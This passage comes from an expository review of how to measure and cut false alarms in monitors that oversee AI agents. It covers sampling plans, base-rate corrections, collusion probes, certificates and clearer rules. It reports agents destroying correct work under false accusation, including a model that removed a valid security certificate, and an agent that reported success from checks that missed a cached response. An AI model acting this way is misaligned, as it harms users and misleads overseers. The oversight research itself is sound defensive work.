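Mohl and colleagues calculated how many records are needed to support different claims. A reviewer who catches a share *t* of flaws and finds none must check about 3/(*pt*) records to rule out a flaw rate above *p*. For a rate of 5%, that is 75 records if people catch 80% of flaws, or 120 if a scanner catches 50%, provided someone confirms every flag. Estimating a flaw rate below 10% to within five percentage points takes about 200 records. Estimating a detection rate takes the most records, because it requires about 100 confirmed flaws. If a tenth of records have a flaw, finding that many means reading about 1,000 records. Even with targeted sampling, Mohl and colleagues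 confirmed only 10 to 62 flaws of each kind.

### Shares of flags and shares of cases

Papers sometimes use the term "false-positive rate" for the share of flags that are false. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which tested AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted errors in copies of 15 machine-learning papers and 15 astrophysics papers and kept one clean copy of each. The clean copies could still contain the original authors' mistakes, so they used a panel of language models and some mechanical checks to judge whether each flag on those copies was false.

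GPT-5.5 reviewed the machine-learning papers with two different prompts, a single sentence and a set of instructions 978 lines long.

| | One-sentence prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors detected | 64% | 81% |
| Flags on the 15 clean copies | 131 | 69 |
| False flags | 12 | 9 |
| False flags per paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of flags that were false | 9% | 13% |

With the long prompt, the model found more of the planted errors and raised fewer false flags (9 instead of 12), yet its "false-positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%. This rate is the share of all comments that are false flags, and it rose because the long prompt roughly halved the number of general comments, which are rarely wrong. An author who has to answer every false flag would prefer the long prompt. The drop from 12 to 9 could easily be chance, but even if it were real, the rate would still have risen while the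 number of false flags fell.

A paper has no fixed number of statements that a reviewer might wrongly flag, so there is no denominator for a false-alarm rate per benign case. Counting false flags per paper avoids this problem and makes systems easy to compare.

### Correcting an observed flag rate

An organisation may know how often its monitor flags cases in live traffic, but not how many of the flags are correct. If an earlier test measured the monitor's error rates, it can work backwards to the base rate. Let *a* be the share of cases flagged, *p* the base rate, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Flags come from bad cases and from benign ones, so

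*a* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The numerator removes the flags that the monitor would raise if every case were benign. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for misbehaviour that the monitor misses. The table applies the formula to a monitor that flags 1.2% of cases and detects 80% of misbehaviour.

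| Assumed false-alarm rate | Specificity | Estimated base rate | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.88% | 59% |
| 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.25% | 17% |
| 1.2% | 98.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 98.5% | −0.38% | – |

A difference of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate from one case in 400 to a negative number, which is impossible. The detection rate matters much less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate in the second row would rise only from 0.25% to 0.34%.

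A negative estimate means the monitor raised fewer flags than its assumed false-alarm rate would produce on purely benign traffic. In a small sample, this can happen by chance. In 100,000 cases, chance can't explain a flag rate of 1.2% when the assumed false-alarm rate is 1.5%, so the rate from the earlier test must be too high for this traffic.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to a language model's verdicts on whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper make similar points, and replaces negative estimates with zero. The estimate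 is negative whenever the classifier marks less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, because it wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar in calibration. The 95% interval for that error rate is about 1% to 9%, so the cut-off is uncertain. A zero produced this way means that the pairs marked as similar can't be distinguished from false alarms, though some pairs may still be similar.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the uncertainties combine. If the flag rate comes from *n* cases, the false-alarm rate from *m₀* benign ones and the detection rate from *m₁* bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

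[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m₀* + *p*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m₁*] / (*t* − *f*)²

When misbehaviour is rare, the *p*² in the last term makes it tiny, while the (1 − *p*)² in the middle term is close to 1. Suppose the 1.2% flag rate comes from 100,000 cases, the 1% false-alarm rate from 1,000 benign cases and the 80% detection rate from 100 bad ones. The middle term then makes up almost 99% of the variance, and the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about −0.5% to 1.0%. The organisation would need about 11,000 known-benign cases to exclude zero from the interval. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot sample, then using the remaining labels where they shorten the interval most. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all of those labels should go to benign cases.

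A published claim that a rare behaviour occurs in 0.25% of cases means little unless it comes with the false-alarm rate and the number of benign cases used to estimate that rate. An upper limit on the base rate is easier to defend. With a flag rate of 1.2% and a detection rate of 80%, the base rate would be 1.5% if every flag were correct, and lower if some were false alarms.

Having reviewers check a random sample of flags gives much better estimates than the correction does, because reviewers examine the flagged cases directly, while the correction relies on the difference between two nearly equal rates. If reviewers uphold 34 of 200 randomly chosen flags, precision is between 12% and 23%. Assuming the detection rate is known to be 80%, the base rate is then between 0.19% and 0.34%.

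Very low detection can make failures look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks AI agents handling transactions in a live service and catches only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no correction can recover a base rate from zero flags. The paper gives an illustrative calculation in which such a checker flags 10% of cases and the true failure rate might be 29% to 56%. A flag rate near zero is therefore not evidence that a behaviour is rare until somebody has measured the detection rate.

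The correction also assumes that the error rates from the earlier test still hold. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the base rate changes, if the monitor's errors depend only on whether a case is good or bad. But a monitor may err more often on one model's output than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference *t* − *f*, which would be 1 for a perfect grader, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The formula divides by this difference, so a smaller difference magnifies calibration errors. In the worse of Fiedler's two subjects, using one model's calibration for both made the better model appear worse, with apparently high confidence.

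The same could happen when a developer compares two agents. Suppose each agent misbehaves in 0.25% of its actions, but the monitor flags 1% of the first agent's benign actions and 0.8% of the second's. If the developer uses the 1% rate to correct both estimates, the result is 0.25% for the first agent and zero for the second.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

When several reviewers judge the same cases, their pattern of agreement gives some information about their error rates. Latent-class models use this pattern to estimate the rates, treating the true status of each case as a hidden variable. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for clinicians who assessed the same patients.

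Their method alternates between two calculations. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and uses those answers to estimate every reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates. It then uses those rates and Bayes's rule to calculate the probability that each case is misbehaviour, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For example, suppose the current estimates are a base rate of 1% and three reviewers who each detect 90% of misbehaviour and flag 2% of benign cases. If two of them flag a case and the third passes it, the odds of misbehaviour are 1/99 × 45 × 45 × (0.10/0.98), or about 2 to 1. The next round uses the corresponding probability, 68%, to re-estimate the reviewers' rates.

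Estimating false-alarm rates from verdicts alone requires at least three reviewers if there is a single stream of cases. Three reviewers' verdicts can combine in eight ways. The shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, so they give seven independent observations for seven unknowns (three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and the base rate). Two reviewers give only three observations for five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if they are applied to two populations with different base rates and each test's error rates are assumed to be the same in both. Each population then gives three observations, for a total of six, and there are six unknowns (two detection rates, two false-alarm rates and two base rates). For monitors, the two populations might be agents doing routine work and agents under attack.

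Both methods assume that reviewers err independently given a case's true status. Benign disagreement breaks this assumption because a reviewer applies the same reading of an unclear rule to a whole group of cases. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 are clear violations, 4,900 are unclear and 95,000 are harmless. If three strict reviewers each flag 90% of the violations, 80% of the unclear actions and 0.5% of the harmless ones, all three will flag the same 2,500 or so unclear actions.

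A model with only two classes, violations and non-violations, cannot treat unclear cases separately. It would classify them as violations and fit the verdicts almost perfectly, estimating a base rate of 5%, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If the rule allows the unclear actions, the base rate is actually 0.1% and each reviewer's false-alarm rate is 4.4%, about nine times the model's estimate. Adding more cases would not correct the error, which would be hard to notice because the model fits so well.

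The transcript scanners appear to behave in this way. During development, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed mostly about whether a record deserved a grade of 0, for no flaw, or 1, for a possible one. Mohl and colleagues take this as a sign that those records were ambiguous. The scanners' errors also depended on the test. In a test of customer-service conversations, GPT-5.4 treated ordinary replies from the other party as leaked answers, but Claude didn't. Such differences between tests would violate Hui and Walter's other assumption, that error rates are the same in both populations.

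Statisticians can add a third class or allow correlated errors, but estimating the extra unknowns requires more reviewers or some trusted labels. A logical alarm doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it gives only bounds on accuracy.

### Finding false alarms from a few safe cases

Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on a few confirmed examples of one class and a large unlabelled mixture of both classes. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* applies it to a queue of alarms. The confirmed examples are 40 agent runs that the monitor passed and somebody verified as safe, and the mixture is the alarms. The classifier ranks the alarms by how likely they are to be false, so that reviewers can start with the most likely false alarms.

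The main difficulty is that the known-safe runs differ from the false alarms. The monitor passed the safe runs and flagged the false alarms, so a simple classifier would learn to repeat the monitor's decisions. The researchers therefore shift the internal representations of the safe runs towards the boundary between passed and flagged runs. They also weaken the training signal that pushes plausible false alarms away from the safe class. Models trained from different random starts produce different rankings, so the researchers train a final model on the rankings that three others share, then adjust its order using similarities between alarms.

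The method was tested on 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and benchmark. Of these alarms, 239 were false, and the share of false alarms ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations. The table gives the average number of false alarms that reviewers would find if they checked only the top of each ranking. The first column of results gives the average for a random order.

| Alarms checked | Random order | Monitor's own scores | Best earlier method | New method |
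|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| 104 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |

The monitors' own scores separated false alarms from correct ones no better than chance, so raising the threshold would have removed both at about the same rate. The new method did much better near the top of the queue, where 84% of the alarms it selected were false.

However, the method can't estimate how many alarms are false. The figures of 39.4% to 57.9% came from the benchmarks' labels, and a team with only the method's ranking couldn't calculate them. If the team checked the 27 top-ranked alarms and assumed the rest were similar, it would conclude that 84% of all alarms were false, when the true figure was 47%. Checking a random sample of alarms avoids this error, which is another case of verification bias. All these percentages are shares of alarms, not false-alarm rates.

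### Moving a threshold to new work

A threshold set on one task may cause more false alarms on another. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) trained probes on models' internal activations to detect groups of agents secretly working together. Some groups debated a committee decision, and others decided whether to approve code changes. They set a threshold for 1% false alarms on one task and used it unchanged on the other. The false-alarm rate was 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

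The probe could still rank the cases, with an AUROC of 0.994 in one direction and 0.966 in the other; only the scale of its scores had changed. At a base rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%, though, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 4% cuts precision from 8% to about 2%. Changing the agents had a larger effect. In a test with retrained models, the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 21% of groups in one honest comparison condition and 28% in the other.

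When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was watching, false alarms fell almost to zero, but the probe's detection rate fell from 87% to 71%. An operator who saw only the drop in flags might think the monitor had improved.

Mohsin and Rahman recommend resetting the threshold using honest traffic from the new task, which requires no examples of misbehaviour. For a target false-alarm rate *α* and *m* benign cases, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position (1 − *α*)(*m* + 1), rounded up. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, this is the 990th score, which leaves nine above the threshold. If new benign cases resemble the old ones, the false-alarm rate will be at most 1% on average over many such calibrations. After a single calibration with 999 cases, it will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

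Stricter false-alarm targets need more data. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 benign cases. With only 999, the threshold would be the highest score among them, so one unusual case could determine it. Mohsin and Rahman used 3,894 benign episodes to measure detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which allowed only four false alarms.

### A sampling plan for one monitor

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 agent actions a week and flags 1,200 of them. The company that runs it wants to know the false-alarm rate and has time for about 1,500 reviews. It first defines what counts as misbehaviour and what counts as one case. It then divides the week's actions into three groups by suspicion score and randomly samples actions from each, covering as many sessions as possible. Reviewers see the actions in shuffled order, without the monitor's verdicts. The violation counts in this example are invented.

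| Group | Actions | Reviewed | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 200 | 34 | 6 | 204 |
| Just below the threshold | 3,800 | 380 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| All others | 95,000 | 950 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Reviewers found 166 false flags in their sample, which scales up to 996 false flags overall. About 99,756 of the 100,000 actions were benign, and dividing 996 by that number gives a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 17%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 23%. That interval puts the false-alarm rate between 0.93% and 1.05%.

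The detection rate is far less certain. If the largest group contains no violations, the monitor caught 204 of 244, or 84%. Reviewers found none in 950 reviews of that group, but by the rule of three it could still contain about 300. In that case, the monitor would have caught only 38% of all violations. The false-alarm rate would stay at 1.0%, because 300 extra violations hardly change the number of benign actions. To show that the largest group contains fewer than 50 violations, reviewers would have to check about 5,700 of its actions and find none.

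A second reviewer should independently judge some of the same actions, and both reviewers should be able to answer "unclear". If the written rule doesn't clearly allow or forbid the actions behind 60 of the 166 false flags, the false-alarm rate is 1.0% if those actions are treated as allowed and about 0.65% if they are treated as forbidden. That gap is several times as wide as the sampling interval, so clarifying the rule would improve the estimate more than reviewing another thousand actions.

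## Designing tasks so that correct behaviour can be checked on the spot

A company whose reviewers disagree about a rule can settle the disagreement before the agent starts work, instead of arguing over each flag afterwards. Correct behaviour is locally verifiable if competent reviewers can confirm it from the material in front of them, using a procedure they agree on. They then don't have to guess at missing facts or choose between readings of the rule, both of which cause false alarms.

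A clearer rule can prevent most false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the strict reviewer raised 4,395 false alarms if the rule allowed the 4,900 unclear actions. Suppose a clearer rule made those actions plainly permitted, so that the reviewer flagged only 0.5% of them, as it did with the harmless ones. False alarms would fall to about 500, and precision would rise from 2% to 15%, with no change to the reviewer or the agent.

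### A task with a scope, a record and a check

The instruction "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify which branches are old, whose branches the agent may delete, or whether it may change anything on the shared server. A user called Anna could specify all of this in a few lines. In the table, a commit is a saved version of the code.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Scope | On the server, delete each branch whose name starts with "anna/", provided its last commit is from before 1 September and the main branch already contains that commit. Delete nothing else. |
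| Record | Before deleting anything, save the server's list of branches, with the identifier and date of each last commit and whether the main branch contains it. Afterwards, save the server's log of deletions from your account. |
| Check | Every branch in the log must meet all the conditions, according to the saved list. |

Two reviewers who disagree about what "old" should mean will still agree that 14 August comes before 1 September. Without the log, a reviewer who compared the branches before and after would blame the agent for any branch a colleague deleted in the meantime. Anna can also undo a deletion, since the main branch still contains the code and the list gives the identifier needed to restore the deleted branch.

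The list and the log come from the server, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what it did. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, call this hard evidence, meaning something a fixed procedure can accept or reject without relying on the agent's reasoning. They argue that the software running an agent should not mark a task as complete until it has such evidence. The requirement can be one line long. For example, "the email cites only real cases" requires looking up each citation, and "the patch passes the developers' tests" requires rerunning the tests. Of the 12 agent systems they examined, only 2 documented such a requirement.

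Defining the task precisely means Anna has to think about it for longer, and the agent will leave some branches she would have been happy to delete. The agent could draft the scope and ask her to approve it. This may work better than asking about each deletion, because Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

### Answers that carry their own proof

Some computer programs are designed so that their answers are easy to check. A certifying algorithm, for example, returns a certificate with every answer, and a separate, simpler program can use the certificate to confirm that the answer is right.

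Suppose an agent must divide jobs between two machines, and certain pairs of jobs conflict and can't share a machine. If each job is a point and a line joins each conflicting pair, the question is whether two colours are enough to give joined points different colours. A conventional program answers only yes or no, so a reviewer who doubts the answer has to solve the problem again. The computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn gives this problem as a standard example for certifying programs, which also return evidence for their answers. Here the evidence is a two-colouring if the answer is yes, and an odd cycle (a closed loop with an odd number of points) if the answer is no.

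Either certificate is easy to check. For a two-colouring, the reviewer looks at each line and confirms that its ends have different colours. For an odd cycle, suppose job A conflicts with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. If A goes on machine 1, B must go on machine 2, C on 1, D on 2 and E on 1. But E conflicts with A, so no division works, whatever the other jobs are.

The second certificate, the odd cycle, is useful for oversight because it lets a monitor confirm that no agent could have finished the task. A monitor that sees an unfinished task may otherwise suspect the agent of cheating or not trying, as one of Kezendirane's monitors did with about half of the honest failures.

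*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* describes a false alarm that such a certificate would have exposed. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, included a test of whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without lines crossing. The test declared some planar networks non-planar. Around 1995 the library's developers rewrote their algorithms to return certificates. The planarity test now returns either the layout of a drawing without crossings or a Kuratowski subgraph, a part of the network that can't be drawn without them. A planar network contains no Kuratowski subgraph, so the test could not have returned a valid certificate for its old error.

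A certificate helps only if reviewers understand why it proves the answer correct and trust the program that checks it. If a correct answer comes with a faulty certificate, the checker will reject the answer. This is a false alarm about the answer, but it does reveal a real fault in the program that produced the certificate.

### Freivalds's check of a matrix product

A check can be much quicker than the work even without a certificate. Suppose a program has multiplied two large tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, and reports the product as *C*. In 1977, as Gasieniec (2016) recounts in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, Freivalds published a way to check the product in time proportional to *n*² for tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

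*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

The check computes *Br* first and then multiplies the result by *A*, so it never multiplies two full matrices. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes about three million operations.

If *C* is the correct product, the two sides are equal for every *r*, so the check never rejects a correct product. If *C* is wrong, a random *r* exposes the error at least half the time. Take

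*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *AB* = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row, and suppose the program reports 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the error goes unnoticed, because this *r* ignores the second column. With *r* = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51). Of the four possible choices of *r*, two expose the error.

After *k* independent rounds, a wrong product has at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of passing, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. Running more rounds brings the detection rate as close to 100% as the checker wants. The false-alarm rate is zero, so every flag is correct, however rare wrong products are.

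That guarantee requires exact arithmetic. The two sides of the equation add the same quantities in different orders, so rounding can make them differ. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A checker that requires exact equality will therefore reject correct products. *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency"* (2016) finds this mistake in a published scheme for checking products computed by an untrusted cloud server. The scheme's equation holds in number systems without rounding, but its designers applied it to real numbers.

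The usual remedy is to accept small differences, which works here because the checker compares only the numbers, not decisions based on them. If the margin exceeds the largest rounding error a correct product could produce, the false alarms disappear again, but the check misses errors smaller than the margin. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) replaces the zeros and ones with random numbers from a bell curve. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then passes with probability zero. With rounding, some wrong products can pass, but larger errors are more likely to be caught.

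### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A mathematical proof can serve as a certificate for a whole program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the verification company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs.

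Such tests can't cover every possible input. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the project, explains that Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library, would not cause a crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked every proof.

No person has to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program. The same holds in pure mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude's version is 13 million lines long, and a computer has checked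 all of it.

A missing proof is much weaker evidence than a valid one. Claude might fail to prove that a library is safe because the library has a bug, or because the proof is hard to find. A monitor that flagged every unproved library would therefore raise false alarms. An input that crashes the program, however, shows that the library has a bug. Such inputs can be hard to find too. Claude found a bug in an image decoder that ordinary testing had missed because it appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Libraries with neither a proof nor a crashing input should be investigated rather than flagged.

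People still have to judge whether the specification describes what they care about. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a family of processor designs, in a simulated Linux environment. Each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions it states, so a library can satisfy its proof and still misbehave in other ways.

### Rules with examples and counterexamples

Most rules for agents are written in ordinary language, so a proof checker can't apply them, but they can still be more or less precise. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how much precision helps, using 2,643 synthetic actions by coding agents. The monitors were mostly decision models, which answer each question with a probability instead of text. The monitors judged each action against 23 rules that describe hazards, such as permanently deleting data or sharing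 a password.

Each rule was a single sentence in one condition and the same sentence with examples and counterexamples in the other. For example, the rule against discarding unsaved changes listed commands that throw work away, along with similar-looking commands that only set it aside or show what a deletion would do. Many of the benign test cases were hard negatives of this kind.

With the examples, the detection rate of a model called Jev 1.14 rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of clean actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% (77 of 252) to 4.8% (12 of 252). Both errors fell, whereas rewriting a monitor's prompt often reduces misses but increases false alarms, as it did for several of the monitors that Yang and colleagues tested. Detection improved for all 23 models in the comparison, and interruptions fell for 22.

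The detection rates are based on violations of individual rules. Measured by action instead, Jev's miss rate fell from 3.1% to 1.3%. At a base rate of 1%, the clearer rules would raise its precision from about 3% to 17%, so five in six flags would still be false. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would reach only about 2%.

Interruptions are common partly because any one of the 23 rules can cause one. With one-sentence rules, Jev wrongly applied an individual rule only 2.5% of the time, yet it interrupted almost a third of clean actions. Beno therefore advises developers to measure interruptions per action.

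The examples seem to work by showing where a rule's boundary lies rather than by giving the models strings to match. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions, the ten strongest models tested lost at most half a percentage point of detection, though some weaker models needed the concrete names. Three strong models did about as well when the same boundaries were written as ordinary paragraphs.

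Several features of the study probably make the result look better than it is. Beno's company, Agent Approve, is building a product that uses these rules. Language models wrote and labelled all the cases. The labels follow the fuller version of each rule, so a model given only the one-sentence version could lose points for a reasonable but different reading. The improvement therefore measures agreement with one rulebook, and users who define hazards differently might benefit less. The gain did carry over to 16 new scenarios, where Jev's interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 clean actions.

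### Putting the evidence within reach

A precise rule doesn't help a monitor that can't find the relevant facts. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sorts the record of an agent's work before the monitor reads it. The tool groups evidence by what the agent was doing, links the groups and keeps a reference to the source of every item. It doesn't use a language model, so it adds no judgements to the record.

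The researchers tested whether monitors could tell when an agent had made a decision the user should check. They used three kinds of case: software with important behaviour its instructions left out, software whose behaviour someone had changed without breaking its tests, and real coding sessions. Each kind had 50 cases with such a decision and 50 without. Each cell of the table gives the share of decisions caught, then the share of cases falsely flagged, first with the raw material and then with the sorted evidence.

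| Monitor | Behaviour left out | Behaviour changed | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% / 28% → 76% / 22% | 84% / 52% → 86% / 58% | 90% / 88% → 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 76% / 22% → 84% / 20% | 86% / 38% → 88% / 22% | 50% / 40% → 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% / 24% → 80% / 16% | 72% / 24% → 76% / 12% | 46% / 36% → 54% / 16% |

Detection rose in all nine comparisons, and false alarms fell in eight. The exception is Luna on changed behaviour, where false alarms rose from 52% to 58%. That is three more cases out of 50, which could be chance. Several of the smaller improvements could also be chance, so the pattern across the table is better evidence than any single result.

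Even with the sorted evidence, Luna also flagged 84% of the real sessions in which the user had nothing to check, so its flags there are almost uninformative. GLM-5.3 improved the most on those sessions. If one session in ten contained a decision worth checking, the share of GLM-5.3's flags that were correct would rise from 12% to 27%.

These gains are consistent with the restaurant experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, where labelled reviews reduced false alarms but longer accounts by the assistant did not. Evidence seems to help when the monitor can trace it to its source and match it to the question.

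Cutting material out can hurt just as much, because a monitor can't find a hazard in text it never receives. When Beno shortened the largest actions to their first 16 kilobytes, ten models that had caught every hazard in the full versions caught only 65%, though the test included just 20 such actions.

### When the deciding fact is out of reach

An agent can also be the target of a false alarm. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when somebody wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem. In each of 365 tasks, the work was correct at the start and the agent had some evidence in its favour, such as a record of who had approved it. But the fact that would refute the accusation was in an outside system the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing fact.

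In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent can see that the certificate has been approved, but only the provider's dashboard shows whether it is valid. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had no replacement and that removing the certificate would cut off secure connections, but removed it anyway. Three other models kept the certificate and asked for the provider to check.

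Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Both models did this less often when they had cited the supporting evidence before making any change, but MiniMax-M2.7 still damaged the work in 19% of those runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 8%.

Mao and colleagues then gave two of the models a rule. Before undoing or deleting verified work, the agent had to present new evidence in its workspace that someone could check independently. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. In a version that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time, the share fell to 11.9%.

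Every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the evidence rule also leads agents to dismiss correct complaints. Where possible, it would be safer to save the deciding fact with the work. For example, a dated copy of the provider's confirmation would let the agent and any reviewer answer part of the accusation on the spot, although they would still have to check whether anything had changed since.

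### Checks that confirm the wrong property

Reviewers can agree on a check that doesn't test the right thing. Anna's reviewers can all confirm that a deleted branch was old and that the main branch contained its code, but a colleague's release script may still refer to the branch by name. The deletion would then pass the check and still break the next release.

Software tests can easily miss a change in a program's behaviour. In their experiment, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to the documented behaviour of programs, and each change left the existing tests passing. One replaced an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what a score measures. The tests were easy to run, and any two reviewers would have agreed on the results, but no test checked how answers were compared.

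In another of their examples, an agent had to confirm that its software could reach an outside service. All four checks passed, and the agent reported success. But the checks tested only whether a response existed and had the right format, and the software had returned a saved response without contacting the service. When the agent had to inspect the evidence behind the result, it found no live requests and corrected its report.

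Ng and colleagues cite a study of AI-written patches for real software bugs. Of the patches that had passed the tests used for grading, 7.8% failed the developers' full set of tests. The grading tests had missed these errors. A narrow check can therefore make a monitor look precise while lowering its detection rate, and a count of false alarms won't include the errors it misses.

Some work has no short check. With three machines instead of two, a reviewer can still quickly confirm a proposed division of the jobs, but an odd cycle no longer proves that a division is impossible. A reviewer who is told that none exists may have to repeat much of the search. Reviewers also need judgement to decide whether a research project was honest or whether a chatbot was right to change the subject, and adding records won't remove that need.

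Designers can often separate the parts of a task that can be checked quickly from those that need more judgement. An agent that writes a market report can attach a source to every figure, so that a reviewer can check the figures quickly and keep the slower second review for the argument. Reviewers also need a category for cases they can't judge from the available evidence. Beno labelled some actions "unknown" because nobody could have judged them from the command alone, and left those labels out of the error rates. In live use, forcing a yes or no on such cases would cause false alarms or misses.

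### Records with gaps

Giving a monitor a record helps only if the record is complete or the monitor allows for its gaps. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Four language models judged whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of the older and newer documents, and in some conditions also a line from an official-looking record of replacements.

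With a correct record, the judges caught at least 47 of 48 citations of replaced standards. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as in force, but they didn't change the texts shown to the judges. The table shows how many of the 24 citations of those standards each judge caught and, after the slash, how many false alarms it raised on 48 correct answers. Each correct answer cited a standard that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

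| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 |

The incomplete record removed most of the false alarms because it was correct about the amended standards. But it also made all four judges miss errors they could have caught by reading the documents. A designer who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the record had improved all four judges.

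After a warning that the record might omit replacements, three of the judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but most of their false alarms also returned. The warning seems to have led them to set the record aside rather than weigh it against the texts, which would have given them no reason to become more suspicious of the amended standards. A few of the false alarms may be defensible, since some amendments introduce a new version of a standard that a reader might reasonably prefer.

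More careful wording helped little. When the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini caught 6 of the 24 errors, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none. With so few cases, the small gains could be due to chance, and every judge still did much worse than it had without the record.

It may be safer to handle gaps in the record outside the judge. A simple program can look up each case, accept any entry it finds, and send the cases with no entry to a judge that sees only the documents. That judge would still raise its usual false alarms, but only on cases the record doesn't cover. Anna's team would need the same arrangement if it kept a list of who owns each branch. A branch with no listed owner may be abandoned, or its owner may never have filled in the list, and the agent can ask the team which is true before it deletes anything.
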